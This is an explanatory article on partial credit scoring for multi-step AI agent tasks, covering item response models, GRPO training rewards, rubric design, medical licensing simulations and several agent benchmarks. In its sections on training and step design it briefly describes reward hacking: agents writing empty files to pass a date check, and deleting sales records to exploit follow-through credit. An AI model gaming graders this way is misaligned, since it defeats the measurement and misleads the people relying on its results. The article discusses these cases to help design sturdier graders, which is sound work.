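# Partial Credit Scoring for Multi-Step Agent and Reasoning Tasks

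## What partial credit scoring is and what it is used for

Partial credit scoring gives a score between failure and success to an attempt that completes only part of a task. School examiners do this when they mark the working as well as the answer, and researchers in educational measurement have had statistical models for such marks since the 1960s. AI researchers now give partial credit to reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate results before they answer, and to agents, which carry out a task over many turns by running commands, editing files and operating software.

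Suppose a data pipeline copies a company's sales records into a database every night and builds summary tables from them, and one morning the totals are wrong. An agent has to find the fault, repair the records it damaged, rebuild the tables, and pass a final check that compares the new totals with the shops' own ledgers. Each of these is a step, a part of the task that a grader (a person, a program or another AI model) scores separately. One run, or attempt at the whole task, completes the first three steps but fails the check because one day's sales were entered twice. Another run misreads a log file and stops. All-or-nothing scoring gives both runs 0. Partial credit scoring, with a quarter of a point per step, gives the first run 0.75 and the second 0.

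*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from XLANG Lab and its collaborators, is a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) that gives partial scores on 108 long computer jobs. The jobs average about 27 checkpoints each. The best agent in the June 2026 tests completed 20.6% of the jobs and had a partial score of 54.8%. If completed jobs count as full marks in the partial score, the unfinished ones still earned about 43% of their points. On the longest jobs, completion fell towards zero while partial scores stayed high. The completion rate is the more relevant figure for someone who wants to hand over a whole job, such as an expense claim, but only the partial scores can separate two agents that both finish nothing.

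### From passed steps to ability

A score of 0.75 describes one run. Usually people want to know about the agent: how good it is at this sort of work, and how much better than another. Item response theory (IRT) is a family of models that connect the two. They give the probability of each score from the ability of whoever attempts an item, written θ, and from properties of the item, which may be a question, a whole task or a step. Nobody observes ability directly; the model infers it from scores. An item's difficulty, b, is its position on the same scale. The simplest model for items that a grader marks right or wrong comes from the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch:

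P(pass) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

The chance of passing depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty. When they are equal, the chance is one half. An agent of ability 1 passes an item of difficulty 2 with probability 1/(1 + e), about 0.27. The scale has no natural zero, so "twice as able" has no meaning on it, though differences do. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, compares the scale to temperature in degrees Celsius.

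The two-parameter model adds a discrimination, a, which is how sharply the chance of passing rises with ability:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

With a = 2, the same agent's chance of success on the same item drops from 0.27 to 0.12, because an item with a higher a separates agents below its difficulty more clearly from those above it.

Both models normally include the assumption of local independence, which means that, for a given ability, success on one item does not help predict success on another. The probability of a pattern of passes and failures is then the product of the probabilities of each pass or failure.

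Under Rasch's model and local independence, the number of items an agent passes is a sufficient statistic for its ability, meaning that it contains all the information about ability in the agent's results. Suppose an agent passes exactly one of two items, whose difficulties are 0 and 2. Passing only the easy one is e², or about 7.4, times as likely as passing only the hard one. That ratio is the same for weak and strong agents because θ cancels out, so once the count is known, learning which item the agent passed adds nothing about its ability. Passing the hard item doesn't count for more because the agent also failed the easy one, and the two facts offset each other. Stanford AIMS Lab proves that Rasch's model is the only one with this property among models in which only θ − b matters. In the two-parameter model, θ does not cancel when discriminations differ, and the right summary is a count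 that weights each passed item by its discrimination.

Ranking agents by average score therefore assumes that Rasch's model holds, and Stanford AIMS Lab advises testing whether the model fits before trusting the average. Scoring steps within one task raises a further problem, because the steps in the pipeline aren't locally independent. An agent that never finds the fault can't identify which records to repair, and tables built from bad records fail the final check however able the agent is. Four verdicts on one pipeline run therefore hold less information than four verdicts on unrelated tasks, and the argument above isn't enough to justify adding them up.

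### What training does with a score

Reinforcement learning uses scores to change an agent, not just to measure it. The model in training is a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each next action or word. The policy produces runs, a reward function turns each run into a number, and the algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the expected reward. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) organises its survey of training methods around that one objective. For agents, the reward is typically all-or-nothing. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a checking program runs at the end and returns 1 if the agent solved the task and 0 otherwise.

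A reward of 0.5 may be excellent on a hard task and poor on an easy one, so an algorithm needs something to compare it with. The older standard method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network, about as large as the policy, to predict the reward to be expected. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, drops the second network. The policy makes a group of runs at the same task, and the algorithm compares them with each other:

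Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ

Here Rᵢ is the reward of run i, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group, and Aᵢ is the run's advantage. The update makes actions more likely if their run has a positive advantage and less likely if it has a negative one, within limits on how far the policy may change in one update. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64, but a group of four is enough to show how partial credit changes the calculation.

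| Rewards in the group | μ | σ | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | no signal |
| 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.28 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.25 | 0.43 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, 1.73 |
| 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.52 | 0.505 | 0.009 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, 1.73 |

The top two rows could describe the same four pipeline runs. All four fail the final check, so an all-or-nothing reward gives them the same score and provides no training signal. A reward per step ranks them, which is the main appeal of partial credit in training.

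The bottom two rows show a problem with dividing by σ, which removes the size of the difference between runs. A run that solves the task when three others fail gets an advantage of 1.73, and so does a run that scores 0.02 points higher than three tied runs. This seldom does much harm when rewards are 0 or 1, but a finely divided partial score often produces small gaps, and some of them will be grader noise. For this reason, *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), which uses a continuous reward, subtracts the mean but does not divide by σ.

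### Rewards for the outcome and rewards for the process

Plain GRPO gives every word of a run the same advantage. If the pipeline run that double-counted one day scores below its group's average, the update discourages its correct diagnosis just as much as the mistake that ruined it. One response is to reward the steps an agent takes (the process) as well as, or instead of, its final result (the outcome). *DeepSeekMath* includes a version of GRPO that rewards the process. A second model scores each reasoning step, the algorithm normalises those scores across the group, and each word's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores of the steps that end at or after it.

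Outcome scores and process scores can each be all-or-nothing or partial. The checkpoints in *OSWorld 2.0* give partial credit for the outcome, because the grader applies them to the final state of the computer and ignores how the agent reached it. A grader who reads the pipeline agent's log to see whether the agent blamed the right component for the right reason is scoring the process.

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) is an early comparison of the two kinds of feedback on grade-school mathematics problems. Final-answer error rates were similar, at 23.5% for models trained on answer correctness and 22.3% for models trained to imitate human solutions. When people checked the reasoning behind the correct answers, they found at least one wrong step in 12.4% of solutions from the best model trained by reinforcement learning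 directly on final answers, against 3.8% for the best process-based method. These percentages are uncertain because the raters often disagreed. They fall to 2.1% and 0.5% if an error counts only when both raters see it, and rise to 22.8% and 7.1% if one rater is enough, but the process-based method does better either way. However, a learned reward model trained only on answer labels closed most of the gap, lowering the rate of wrong reasoning from 12.4% to 5.5%, so labels on individual steps weren't strictly necessary on this dataset.

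### Measuring a fixed system and training a changing one

People often want to use one partial score for both evaluation and training. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), which covers long command-line tasks, recommends intermediate rewards to distinguish an agent that nearly finishes from one that makes little progress, and to give feedback during training before a long run ends.

An evaluator comparing a fixed set of agents needs scores that put them in the right order, preferably at the right distances, while training with GRPO requires only the differences between runs at the same task. If every run passes a step worth 0.25, the reported pipeline score is 0.25 higher, but the GRPO advantages don't change because every reward in the group rises by the same amount. A reward can therefore be far too generous on one task and far too harsh on another and still work well for training,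 although it would be useless for comparing results across the two tasks.

Flaws in the grader matter more when its scores are used to train agents than when they are used to rank them. Suppose a program decides whether an agent rebuilt the tables by looking for table files with today's date. Among ordinary agents trying to do the job, nearly every run with new files will also have rebuilt the tables, so the shortcut hardly affects a ranking. If the same program supplies a training reward, a run that writes empty files also gets credit. The update then makes writing empty files more likely, and after enough rounds a file's date is no longer evidence that the tables were rebuilt. Raising the reward without doing what it was meant to measure is called reward hacking. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Design* calls the general pattern "extremal Goodhart", in which a benchmark that ranks typical models reliably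 may fail badly on a model built to maximise it.

IRT does not avoid this problem, because it estimates difficulty from the results of particular agents at a particular time. If training teaches a trick for one step, more runs pass it and its estimated difficulty falls, even though the work is as hard as before. Truong, Goodman and colleagues (2026) treat measuring a capability that changes over time, possibly in response to the measurement, as a problem common to classrooms and AI evaluation. Learned graders go out of date in a similar way. *DeepSeekMath* warns that an old reward model may not suffice for a policy that has since changed, and tries retraining it on the policy's newer outputs mixed with 10% of older data. Evidence that a scheme measures well therefore does not establish that it is safe to train on.

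### From graded answers to rubric rewards

Psychometric work on partial credit begins with Samejima (1968). *Estimation of Latent Ability Using a Response Pattern of Graded Scores* showed how to estimate ability from free-response items that markers score in grades, and Samejima's 1969 monograph made the graded response model known. David Andrich published a rating scale model for ordered categories in 1978. Masters (1982), in *A Rasch Model for Partial Credit Scoring*, extended Andrich's model so that items could have different numbers of score levels. *The Partial Credit Model and the One-Item Rating Scale Model*, by Linacre, shows that the two models are equivalent for a single item. The partial credit model's name can suggest that its parameters are the difficulties of steps solved one after another, but Verhelst and Verstralen argue in *Some Considerations on the Partial Credit Model*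 that they are not, which bears directly on the pipeline.

AI researchers mostly came to partial credit through the distinction between outcome and process. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reviews dozens of models that score reasoning steps, including one whose rewards follow the proportion of the task completed. Rubrics, which are lists of written requirements that usually carry points, spread over the same period. *TRCA* (2026) turns a rubric into a reward on each action, with credit for finding useful information and meeting requirements, and a deduction for commands that cannot run. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) credits a chain of reasoning for progress along a reference solution even when no run reaches the answer. For evaluation, *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories*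 (2026) lets the grader abstain when the saved record of a run shows too little evidence. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data* lists partial credit among the ordinary kinds of benchmark score, but notes that the older statistical models for it, the graded response and partial credit models, are still less common in AI evaluation.

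## Choosing which steps earn credit

The four pipeline steps (find the fault, repair the records, rebuild the tables, pass the ledger check) are one way to divide that job. An evaluator could instead give a point for each table or for opening the right log file, or have an experienced engineer score each run out of ten. These schemes can rank the same runs differently. A statistical model applied later can't recover information the grader didn't record.

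### The state of the work or the actions taken

For each step, a grader can score the outcome by checking the state of the work at the end of the run, or score the process by checking the actions the agent took along the way. State checks accept any route to the result, can often be automated, and give no credit for actions that don't achieve it. Cisco's Packet Tracer, a simulator for teaching computer networking, uses state checks. As Clauser, Margolis and colleagues explain in *Issues in Simulation-Based Assessment*, an instructor builds a correct network, the software lists how it differs from the one students start with, and the instructor picks the differences that count. For example, the instructor may count the choice of router but not a computer's exact address. The software can also try to send data across the student's network to test whether it works, however it is configured.

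Action checks cover what the final state doesn't show. An agent may reach the right total by luck, or do damage on the way. For example, an agent in *OSWorld 2.0* could push a code repository to GitLab and publish a secret access key with it, so the benchmark has separate safety reports. Similarly, the US medical licensing exam gives a doctor a low score for never ruling out a dangerous diagnosis, even if the simulated patient recovers.

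An evaluator who scores states also has to decide when to score them. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* runs its grader every 30 minutes for three hours. In 65 runs, the final score was more than 0.05 below the score at 30 or 60 minutes, mostly in games and puzzles, where a later move can undo earlier progress. Scoring only the final state penalizes the agent for lost progress, which is right if somebody is going to use the result. An evaluator who wants to know whether the agent can do a step at all might prefer to score the best state it reached.

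### One order or several routes

Requiring steps in a fixed order makes a log easier to grade, but it can penalise people who know a better route. The National Board of Medical Examiners had this problem in 1989 and 1990, when it tried out patient simulations with medical students. Julian (1990), in *Scoring Computerized Patient Simulations*, describes how a committee reviewed scoring items that fitted the Rasch model badly. Some items required one action to come after another, but the high scorers had requested both at the same time. When able people fail an item more often than the model predicts, the scoring key may be wrong.

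Sometimes the order of the steps is part of the task. A doctor should take a bacterial culture before giving an antibiotic, because the drug may kill the bacteria the laboratory needs to grow. The pipeline agent should copy the damaged records before it changes them, but it can read the log and query the database in either order. A reasonable policy is to require an order only where reversing it gives a worse result.

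*OSWorld 2.0* mostly avoids the issue by comparing the final state with every checkpoint, in no fixed order. As a result, a checkpoint can't verify that one step came before another unless the order left a trace, such as a timestamp or a backup file.

### Many small steps or a few larger ones

In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) split tasks into steps about as small as anyone has used. Agents have to rebuild a machine learning paper's experiments from scratch. The rubrics for 20 papers contain 8,316 pass/fail requirements, or about 416 per paper. The team kept splitting requirements until an expert who knew the paper could check each one in less than 15 minutes. Small requirements are easier to judge, and they let graders give some credit to attempts that get only a little way.

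In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, the predecessor of version 2.0, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) preferred a small number of subtasks that are each meaningful on their own. Scores can still be fine-grained without hundreds of steps, because a subtask may return a fraction, such as the share of unseen examples on which the agent's program gives the right output.

Splitting a step into several checks can increase its share of the score just because its parts are easy to list, even if nobody decided that the step matters more. Suppose the pipeline has twelve summary tables and the evaluator replaces "rebuild the tables", one of four checks, with one check per table. There are now 15 checks, and if each is worth the same, the tables account for 80% of the score instead of 25%.

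A tree of requirements prevents this. The evaluator first divides the credit among the main steps and then divides each step's share among its parts, so each table gets 1/4 × 1/12 = 1/48 of the total, and splitting a step does not change its weight. *PaperBench* uses such a tree and weights each requirement by its importance, not necessarily its difficulty. Its rubrics range from 94 to 2,551 nodes, but the main result is an average over papers, so each paper counts equally regardless of the size of its rubric.

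Steps in a tree still depend on each other. If one script builds all the tables, the twelve checks will nearly always pass or fail together.

### Separate criteria or one overall judgement

An analytic rubric has separate criteria, each with its own verdict, and a rule for combining the verdicts. With a holistic rubric, the grader makes one judgement of the whole performance, often on a short scale with a description of each level. Analytic scoring shows where the work went wrong and lets a second grader dispute a particular verdict. But no list of criteria is complete, and a good grader scoring holistically can consider how the parts fit together and respond to a brilliant shortcut or a dangerous blunder that a list would miss.

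In *High-Fidelity Simulation to Evaluate Diagnostic Reasoning Reveals Failure to Detect Viral Encephalitis*, raters agreed more closely on a global rating than on a checklist of critical actions. They scored medical trainees at four levels of training, who all managed the same simulated patient. Agreement between raters (on a scale where 1 is perfect) was 0.94 for the global rating and 0.76 for the checklist. Level of training accounted for 62% of the variation in global ratings and 38% of the variation in checklist scores. On the checklist items for diagnostic tests, the least trained group averaged 4.5 and the most trained 5.5, a difference that was not statistically significant.

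This was a single case, and an experienced doctor's confident manner may have raised the global rating. It is still evidence that dividing a judgement into items doesn't automatically make it more reliable, and that the items may not add up to what an expert means by good work, but it isn't a reason to abandon checklists.

Agent evaluators mostly use analytic scoring, which scores each item separately, partly because programs can check many of the items. Even where *OSWorld 2.0* relies on an AI grader, the grader answers a checklist of yes/no questions instead of giving an overall mark.

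### Marks for method, accuracy and follow-through

Many mathematics mark schemes use different kinds of marks to handle steps that depend on each other. A method mark (M) rewards a valid method even if the arithmetic is wrong. An accuracy mark (A) rewards the right value, normally only if the candidate has also earned the corresponding method mark. A follow-through mark rewards a wrong value that follows correctly from an earlier wrong value.

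In one example question, a tank holds 1,200 litres of oil and 15% leaks out. The owner divides the rest equally among 12 barrels and sells it at £0.80 a litre. How much is each barrel worth? A candidate calculates the leak as 120 litres instead of 180 and makes no other mistake.

| Candidate's working | Correct value | Without follow-through | With follow-through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 × 1,200 = 120 litres lost | 180 | M1 A0 | M1 A0 |
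| (1,200 − 120) ÷ 12 = 90 litres per barrel | 85 | M1 A0 | M1 A1 |
| 90 × £0.80 = £72 | £68 | M1 A0 | M1 A1 |
| Total | | 3 out of 6 | 5 out of 6 |

All-or-nothing marking gives this answer 0. The slip loses three marks without follow-through and one with it. Some schemes reserve the last accuracy mark for the correct final answer, which would make the total 4.

The American exam for certified public accountants automates something similar. Candidates fill in a spreadsheet. According to Clauser and colleagues, the scoring program can calculate the expected value of one cell from what the candidate entered in another, so one wrong entry doesn't have to make all the later ones wrong.

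An evaluator could do the same for the pipeline. The grader uses a trusted program to build tables from the records as the agent left them, then compares the result with the agent's tables. An agent that missed one damaged record can then still earn credit for the table step. This better tests whether the agent can build tables, but the company's totals are still wrong, so the final ledger check shouldn't allow follow-through.

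An agent can exploit follow-through credit by deleting all the sales records, which makes the table step trivial because the correct tables for no data are empty. Human examiners face a milder form of this problem, and often give fewer follow-through marks when an early error makes the rest of the question easier. A training reward needs an explicit rule, such as giving no credit for the table step unless nearly all the original sales are still in the database. Making credit for one step conditional on another is called prerequisite gating.

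### Scoring doctors on simulated patients

Long agent tasks probably have their closest human counterpart in the computer-based case simulations of the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), which medical graduates with an MD must pass to practise. The exam had included these simulations for nearly two decades when Margolis and Clauser (2020) described their scoring, and the organisers were later recruiting candidates to test new software for the simulations (USMLE, 2024).

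In 2013 the last stage of the exam had 480 multiple-choice questions and 12 simulated cases. Each case opens with a short description of a patient, after which candidates get no prompts. They examine the patient, move them between the emergency department, the ward and home, and type in orders. The software recognised nearly 9,000 terms for more than 2,300 tests and treatments. USMLE's *Inside Step 3 CCS* (2022) distinguishes real time, the time a candidate has to complete the case, from simulated time. Test results come back only after enough simulated time has passed, while the patient gets better or worse depending on the illness and the candidate's orders.

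The early scoring keys that Julian describes covered both beneficial and harmful actions. A committee specified which actions were essential to take or to avoid, with partial credit for timeliness, sequence and appropriateness. It also reviewed orders that nobody had anticipated, and those it added to the key were usually risks to avoid. This review is worth copying for agent tasks, because agents also often take actions that nobody listed.

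A doctor who acts late in a simulated case can lose a single point or have the score for the whole case capped. In one example from Clauser and colleagues, a bacterial culture earns its point only if the doctor orders it within 8 simulated hours and before any antibiotic. In another, a doctor who has not ordered a chest X-ray before hour 4 can score at most 3 on the case, however good the rest of the treatment is.

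The exam first used regression to match its scores to expert judgement. Experts rated each performance in a sample as a whole, and the regression found the weights on a handful of recorded features, such as the number of beneficial actions, that best reproduced their ratings. The computer then applied those weights to everyone. This is a compromise between the two kinds of rubric, because the items are analytic but the weights come from holistic judgements. In a trial with seven cases, *Scoring a Performance-Based Assessment by Modeling the Judgments of Experts* found that these scores matched expert ratings substantially better than raw scores did. Clauser and colleagues conclude from the wider research that regression scores generally agree with human judges slightly better than one human judge agrees with the others.

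The exam later changed to explicit rules, which experts can read and challenge. A 1997 comparison found that rule-based scores matched expert ratings less well than regression scores did, but by 2010 the gap had almost closed, possibly because the researchers had become better at getting experts to explain their rules. More worryingly, a 2013 study found that when different groups of experts wrote rules for the same cases, the resulting scores correlated only moderately. In an earlier study, regression scores based on separate groups of experts had agreed closely. A rubric can therefore match the judgment of the experts who wrote it and still depend partly on which experts were chosen. An evaluator with enough resources should have a second group independently write a rubric for a few tasks, then check whether the agents rank in the same order under both.

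The field tests also bear on how to spend a limited budget. In Julian's account, scores on any two cases had an average correlation of only 0.35, and eight cases together reached a reliability of 0.80 in obstetrics and gynaecology and 0.75 in surgery. The standard formula for the reliability of k equally good cases with average correlation r is

reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = 0.35, this gives 0.35 for one case and 0.81 for eight. A doctor who manages one patient well may do badly with the next, and adding checkpoints to the first case won't reveal that. If agents are similarly uneven, adding tasks will usually help more than adding steps within a task.

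### How three agent benchmarks define a step

*OSWorld 2.0* has an average of 27.25 checkpoints per task, and programs grade most of them by inspecting files and application data. AI graders judge questions such as whether an edited image meets the visual requirements. They supply 11.53% of the total score and no more than half of the score on any one task. The benchmark's makers tested each AI grader's prompt on correct results, and on incorrect ones that were easy to mistake for correct, before accepting it. Two people completed each task and several leading agents attempted it, to expose solutions that the scoring had missed.

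Li and colleagues also score the final state, and their task score is a weighted average:

R = (w₁r₁ + … + w_K r_K) / (w₁ + … + w_K)

Here r_k is the score on subtask k, between 0 and 1, and w_k is its weight. The weights are equal by default, but the final goal can count for more. If the ledger check has twice the weight of each of the other three pipeline steps, a run that fails only that check scores 3/5 = 0.6 instead of 0.75. The agent can see some of the checks while it works, but these mainly cover file formats and simple examples, and carry little weight. Most of the credit depends on hidden cases with harder inputs, such as renamed fields, missing values or rotated images.

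*PaperBench* comes closest to a mathematics mark scheme. A "code development" requirement gives credit for code that looks correct, much like a method mark. An "execution" requirement gives credit if a particular part of the experiment has run, and a "result match" requirement gives credit if the output supports the paper's finding. The results alone would be enough to decide whether an agent had replicated the paper, but *PaperBench* includes the other two types so that scores improve gradually as agents get better.

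Credit for the early steps is a poor substitute for credit for the rest. Starace and colleagues also offer a version of the benchmark that scores only the code requirements, which cuts grading costs by about 85%. For OpenAI's o1 model, scores on this version had a correlation of only 0.48 with scores on the full benchmark, even though the full score also includes the code requirements. An evaluator who grades only the code therefore learns rather little about whether the experiments work.

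### Partial scores beside completion rates

Several of these benchmarks report both a partial score and the share of tasks each agent fully completed. The last column of the table extends the earlier estimate for *OSWorld 2.0* to other agents. It gives the average credit on unfinished tasks, assuming completed tasks earn full marks.

| Benchmark | Agent | Partial score | Fully completed | Credit on unfinished tasks |
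|---|---|---|---|---|
| *OSWorld 2.0* | Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% | 20.6% | 43% |
| *OSWorld 2.0* | GPT-5.5 | 49.5% | 13.0% | 42% |
| *OSWorld 2.0* | Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.9% | 18.2% | 38% |
| *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* | Grok 4.5 | 51% | 19.6% | 39% |
| *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* | GPT-6-astra | 69% | 42.9% | 46% |

GPT-5.5 is slightly ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 on partial score but well behind it on completed tasks, so which model ranks higher depends on the metric. Li and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.74 between mean score and pass rate (the share of tasks scoring at least 0.95) across 17 models. The two rankings are clearly related, but many pairs of models could still be ordered differently.

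Partial scores help most when few models finish, and ten of those 17 models completed no tasks. There were also 90 near-misses, with scores from 0.75 to 0.95, compared with 50 passes.

An agent that scores 0.9 on a task may still have more than a tenth of the work left. On *OSWorld 2.0*, Claude Opus 4.8 used about six times as many output tokens (units of generated text) as GPT-5.5. Its partial score was only about five points higher, but it completed 20.6% of tasks, compared with 13.0% for GPT-5.5. These are different models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using more tokens, but it fits the common experience that the last few items on a list take the longest.

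The gap between all-or-nothing and partial-credit scores is widest on the 30 tasks in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* where agents have to reproduce the behaviour of scientific or engineering software from examples. All-or-nothing scores average 0.221 on these tasks, and scores on a six-stage scale average 0.653. The paper takes this as evidence that all-or-nothing scoring discards a lot of real progress. That may be true, but very easy early stages would produce the same gap, so evaluating the claim requires checking what agents must do to pass each stage.

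### Tests of a good step

A good step leaves something that the grader can observe. "Find the fault" does not meet this standard as worded, because an agent may understand the fault without writing it down, or write down a lucky guess. The evaluator could require a written diagnosis, or could run the damaged night's data through the repaired pipeline and compare the totals. Starace and colleagues similarly chose to run the agents' code because, in practice, nobody can fully establish that research code is correct just by reading it.

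A step must also be necessary for the goal. The quickest way to check is to look for good runs that fail the step, as the medical examiners did when their best candidates ignored the required order. For example, an agent can correct the sales records by restoring the whole database from a backup, without repairing any individual record. "The records are correct" is therefore a better step than "the agent repaired the records".

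It also matters whether someone can satisfy the step without doing the work. Another part of the USMLE used actors as patients, and candidates received a point for each important piece of medical history they obtained. Candidates began to memorise lists of questions, with help from commercial test-preparation books, and ask as many as time allowed. Clauser and colleagues recount that the examiners then dropped the checklist and instead scored the history that candidates wrote down after seeing the patient. If medical students find such shortcuts with a few months of preparation, a training algorithm with thousands of runs will surely find them too. The audits for *OSWorld 2.0* looked for them. In one example, a task requires the shortest walking route but the grader checks only the waypoints, so a driving route would also earn credit. An easy precaution is to grade a run that does nothing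 and a run that deliberately cheats before grading any real ones.

Finally, no achievement should count twice. Checks can overlap and still each add information. A run that passes the ledger check must also have rebuilt the tables, but a run can rebuild the tables and still fail the ledger check, as the one with the double-counted day did. Twelve checks on tables built by the same script add little beyond the first, because their results will almost always match. When two checks have given the same result on every run so far, the evaluator can usually merge them without losing information.

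## Choosing a statistical model for ordered scores

Once an evaluator has chosen the steps, a run can end with any of several ordered scores. To keep the numbers small, this example omits the ledger check and scores the pipeline task from 0 to 3, with one point each for finding the fault, repairing the records and rebuilding the tables. Rasch's formula gives one probability, that of a pass. A model of the pipeline scores must give four probabilities at each level of ability, one for each score, and they must add up to 1.

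The usual solution is to break the score into yes-or-no decisions, three of them for four possible scores, and apply Rasch's formula to each one. Penfield (2014), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Polytomous Item Response Theory Models*, builds the common models this way. They differ in which runs a decision covers and in which scores count as success. Suppose 100 runs by equally able agents include 20 that score 0, 40 that score 1, 30 that score 2 and 10 that score 3. The second decision then looks like this:

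| Model | Runs in the decision | Success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded response | all runs | a score of 2 or 3 | 40/100 = 0.40 |
| Partial credit | runs that scored 1 or 2 | a score of 2 | 30/70 = 0.43 |
| Sequential | runs that scored at least 1 | a score of 2 or 3 | 40/80 = 0.50 |

In the formulas below, F(x) stands for Rasch's curve, 1 / (1 + exp(−x)).

### The decisions behind each model

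Samejima's graded response model gives the chance that a run reaches a score or goes beyond it:

P(score ≥ k) = F(a(θ − b_k))

To get the chance of one particular score, subtract the chance of beating it:

P(score = k) = P(score ≥ k) − P(score ≥ k + 1)

The chance of scoring at least 0 is 1, and the chance of scoring above the maximum is 0. The boundary b_k is the ability at which half of all runs score k or more. *A Taxonomy of Polytomous Item Response Models* (2020) notes that this is the only one of the three models whose decisions don't depend on already knowing part of the result. The evaluator can also merge two scores without changing the other boundaries. For example, merging scores 1 and 2 into "partly done" removes b₂ and leaves b₁ and b₃ unchanged.

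Masters's partial credit model looks only at runs with one of two neighbouring scores:

P(score = k, given a score of k − 1 or k) = F(θ − b_k)

Dividing the chance of success by the chance of failure gives a simpler form of the same assumption:

P(score = k) / P(score = k − 1) = exp(θ − b_k)

Here b_k is the ability at which scores k − 1 and k are equally likely. Multiplying these ratios from the bottom up gives each score a weight relative to score 0:

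W₀ = 1, and W_k = exp((θ − b₁) + … + (θ − b_k))

The probability of score k is its share of the total weight, W_k / (W₀ + … + W_m), where m is the maximum score. Every parameter enters the total, so changing one changes the probability of every score.

In the sequential model, a run attempts step k only after passing step k − 1:

P(score ≥ k, given a score of at least k − 1) = F(θ − b_k)

If p_k is the chance that a run passes step k after passing all earlier steps, a run scores exactly 2 by passing two steps and failing the third, so P(score = 2) = p₁ × p₂ × (1 − p₃). The probability of the top score is the product of all the p_k. Gerhard Tutz published the model in 1990, and Verhelst and Verstralen recount that a Dutch group developed it independently at about the same time. Linacre (1991), in *Beyond Partial Credit*, compares it to a high-jump competition. A jumper who goes out at one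 height never tries the next, so the result at the next height is missing, not a failure.

### One set of numbers in three models

For an agent of ability 0, with a discrimination of 1 and parameters b₁ = −1, b₂ = 0.5 and b₃ = 1.5, Rasch's curve gives F(1) = 0.7311, F(−0.5) = 0.3775 and F(−1.5) = 0.1824 for the three decisions. The graded response model subtracts these numbers, while the sequential model multiplies them.

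The weights in the partial credit model are 1 for score 0, exp(1) = 2.7183 for score 1, exp(1 − 0.5) = 1.6487 for score 2, and exp(1 − 0.5 − 1.5) = 0.3679 for score 3. They sum to 5.7349.

| Score | Graded response | Partial credit | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 − 0.7311 = 0.269 | 1 / 5.7349 = 0.174 | 1 − 0.7311 = 0.269 |
| 1 | 0.7311 − 0.3775 = 0.354 | 2.7183 / 5.7349 = 0.474 | 0.7311 × 0.6225 = 0.455 |
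| 2 | 0.3775 − 0.1824 = 0.195 | 1.6487 / 5.7349 = 0.287 | 0.7311 × 0.3775 × 0.8176 = 0.226 |
| 3 | 0.182 | 0.3679 / 5.7349 = 0.064 | 0.7311 × 0.3775 × 0.1824 = 0.050 |

The graded response and sequential models give the same probability for score 0 because both start by comparing 0 with all higher scores across all runs, but their probabilities for the higher scores differ. Even with every parameter equal, the agent is more than three times as likely to get full marks under the graded response model as under the sequential model.

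This is because 0.1824 is a share of a different group of runs in each model. In the graded response model, it is the share of all runs that score 3. In the sequential model, it is the share of runs reaching step 3 that pass it, and only 28% of runs reach that step. In the partial credit model, it is the share of runs scoring 2 or 3 that score 3. The table's values confirm this, since 0.064 / (0.287 + 0.064) = 0.182.

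If the agent's ability rises to 1.5, the value of b₃, its chance of full marks is 50% in the graded response model, 42% in the partial credit model and 34% in the sequential model. A published difficulty of 1.5 for the last point of a task therefore means little unless the publisher also names the model.

### Discrimination and outcomes without an order

Masters's model has no discrimination parameter, so it assumes that every task separates weak from strong agents equally sharply. Muraki, in *A Generalized Partial Credit Model* (1992), removed that restriction by replacing each θ − b_k with a(θ − b_k), where each task has its own a. If a is 2 in the worked example, the chances that an agent of ability 0 scores 0, 1, 2 or 3 become 0.089, 0.657, 0.242 and 0.012. Neighbouring scores are still equally likely at the same abilities, but the chances change faster around those points.

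Muraki fitted both versions to the answers of 3,679 American eighth-graders to 16 mathematics questions, four of which had more than two possible scores. Letting discrimination vary reduced a standard measure of misfit (minus twice the log likelihood) from 69,688 to 68,748. If all the questions had the same discrimination, the 16 extra parameters would have reduced it by only about 16.

In the partial credit model, as in Rasch's, an agent's total score is a sufficient statistic for its ability. Muraki's discriminations improve the fit, but the evaluator then has to weight each task's score before summing to get a sufficient statistic. The total is not sufficient in the graded response and sequential models, even when all discriminations are equal. Anyone who ranks agents by their total partial score is therefore implicitly relying on the partial credit model.

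Some outcomes have no obvious order. A pipeline run might end in a correct repair, a wrong repair, a request for help or a timeout, and it isn't clear whether asking for help should score above a wrong repair. Bock's nominal model, from 1972, gives each outcome j its own intercept c_j and slope a_j:

P(outcome j) = exp(c_j + a_jθ) / (the sum of the same expression over all outcomes)

In the nominal model, outcomes with higher slopes become more likely relative to those with lower slopes as ability rises. Muraki shows that the generalized partial credit model is a special case of the nominal model in which the slopes for scores 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 0, a, 2a and 3a. An evaluator can therefore fit the nominal model first and check the order of the slopes. If requests for help have a higher slope than wrong repairs, they become more common relative to wrong repairs as ability rises. This is some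 support for scoring them higher, but it isn't conclusive, because a company may have its own reasons for preferring one kind of failure to another.

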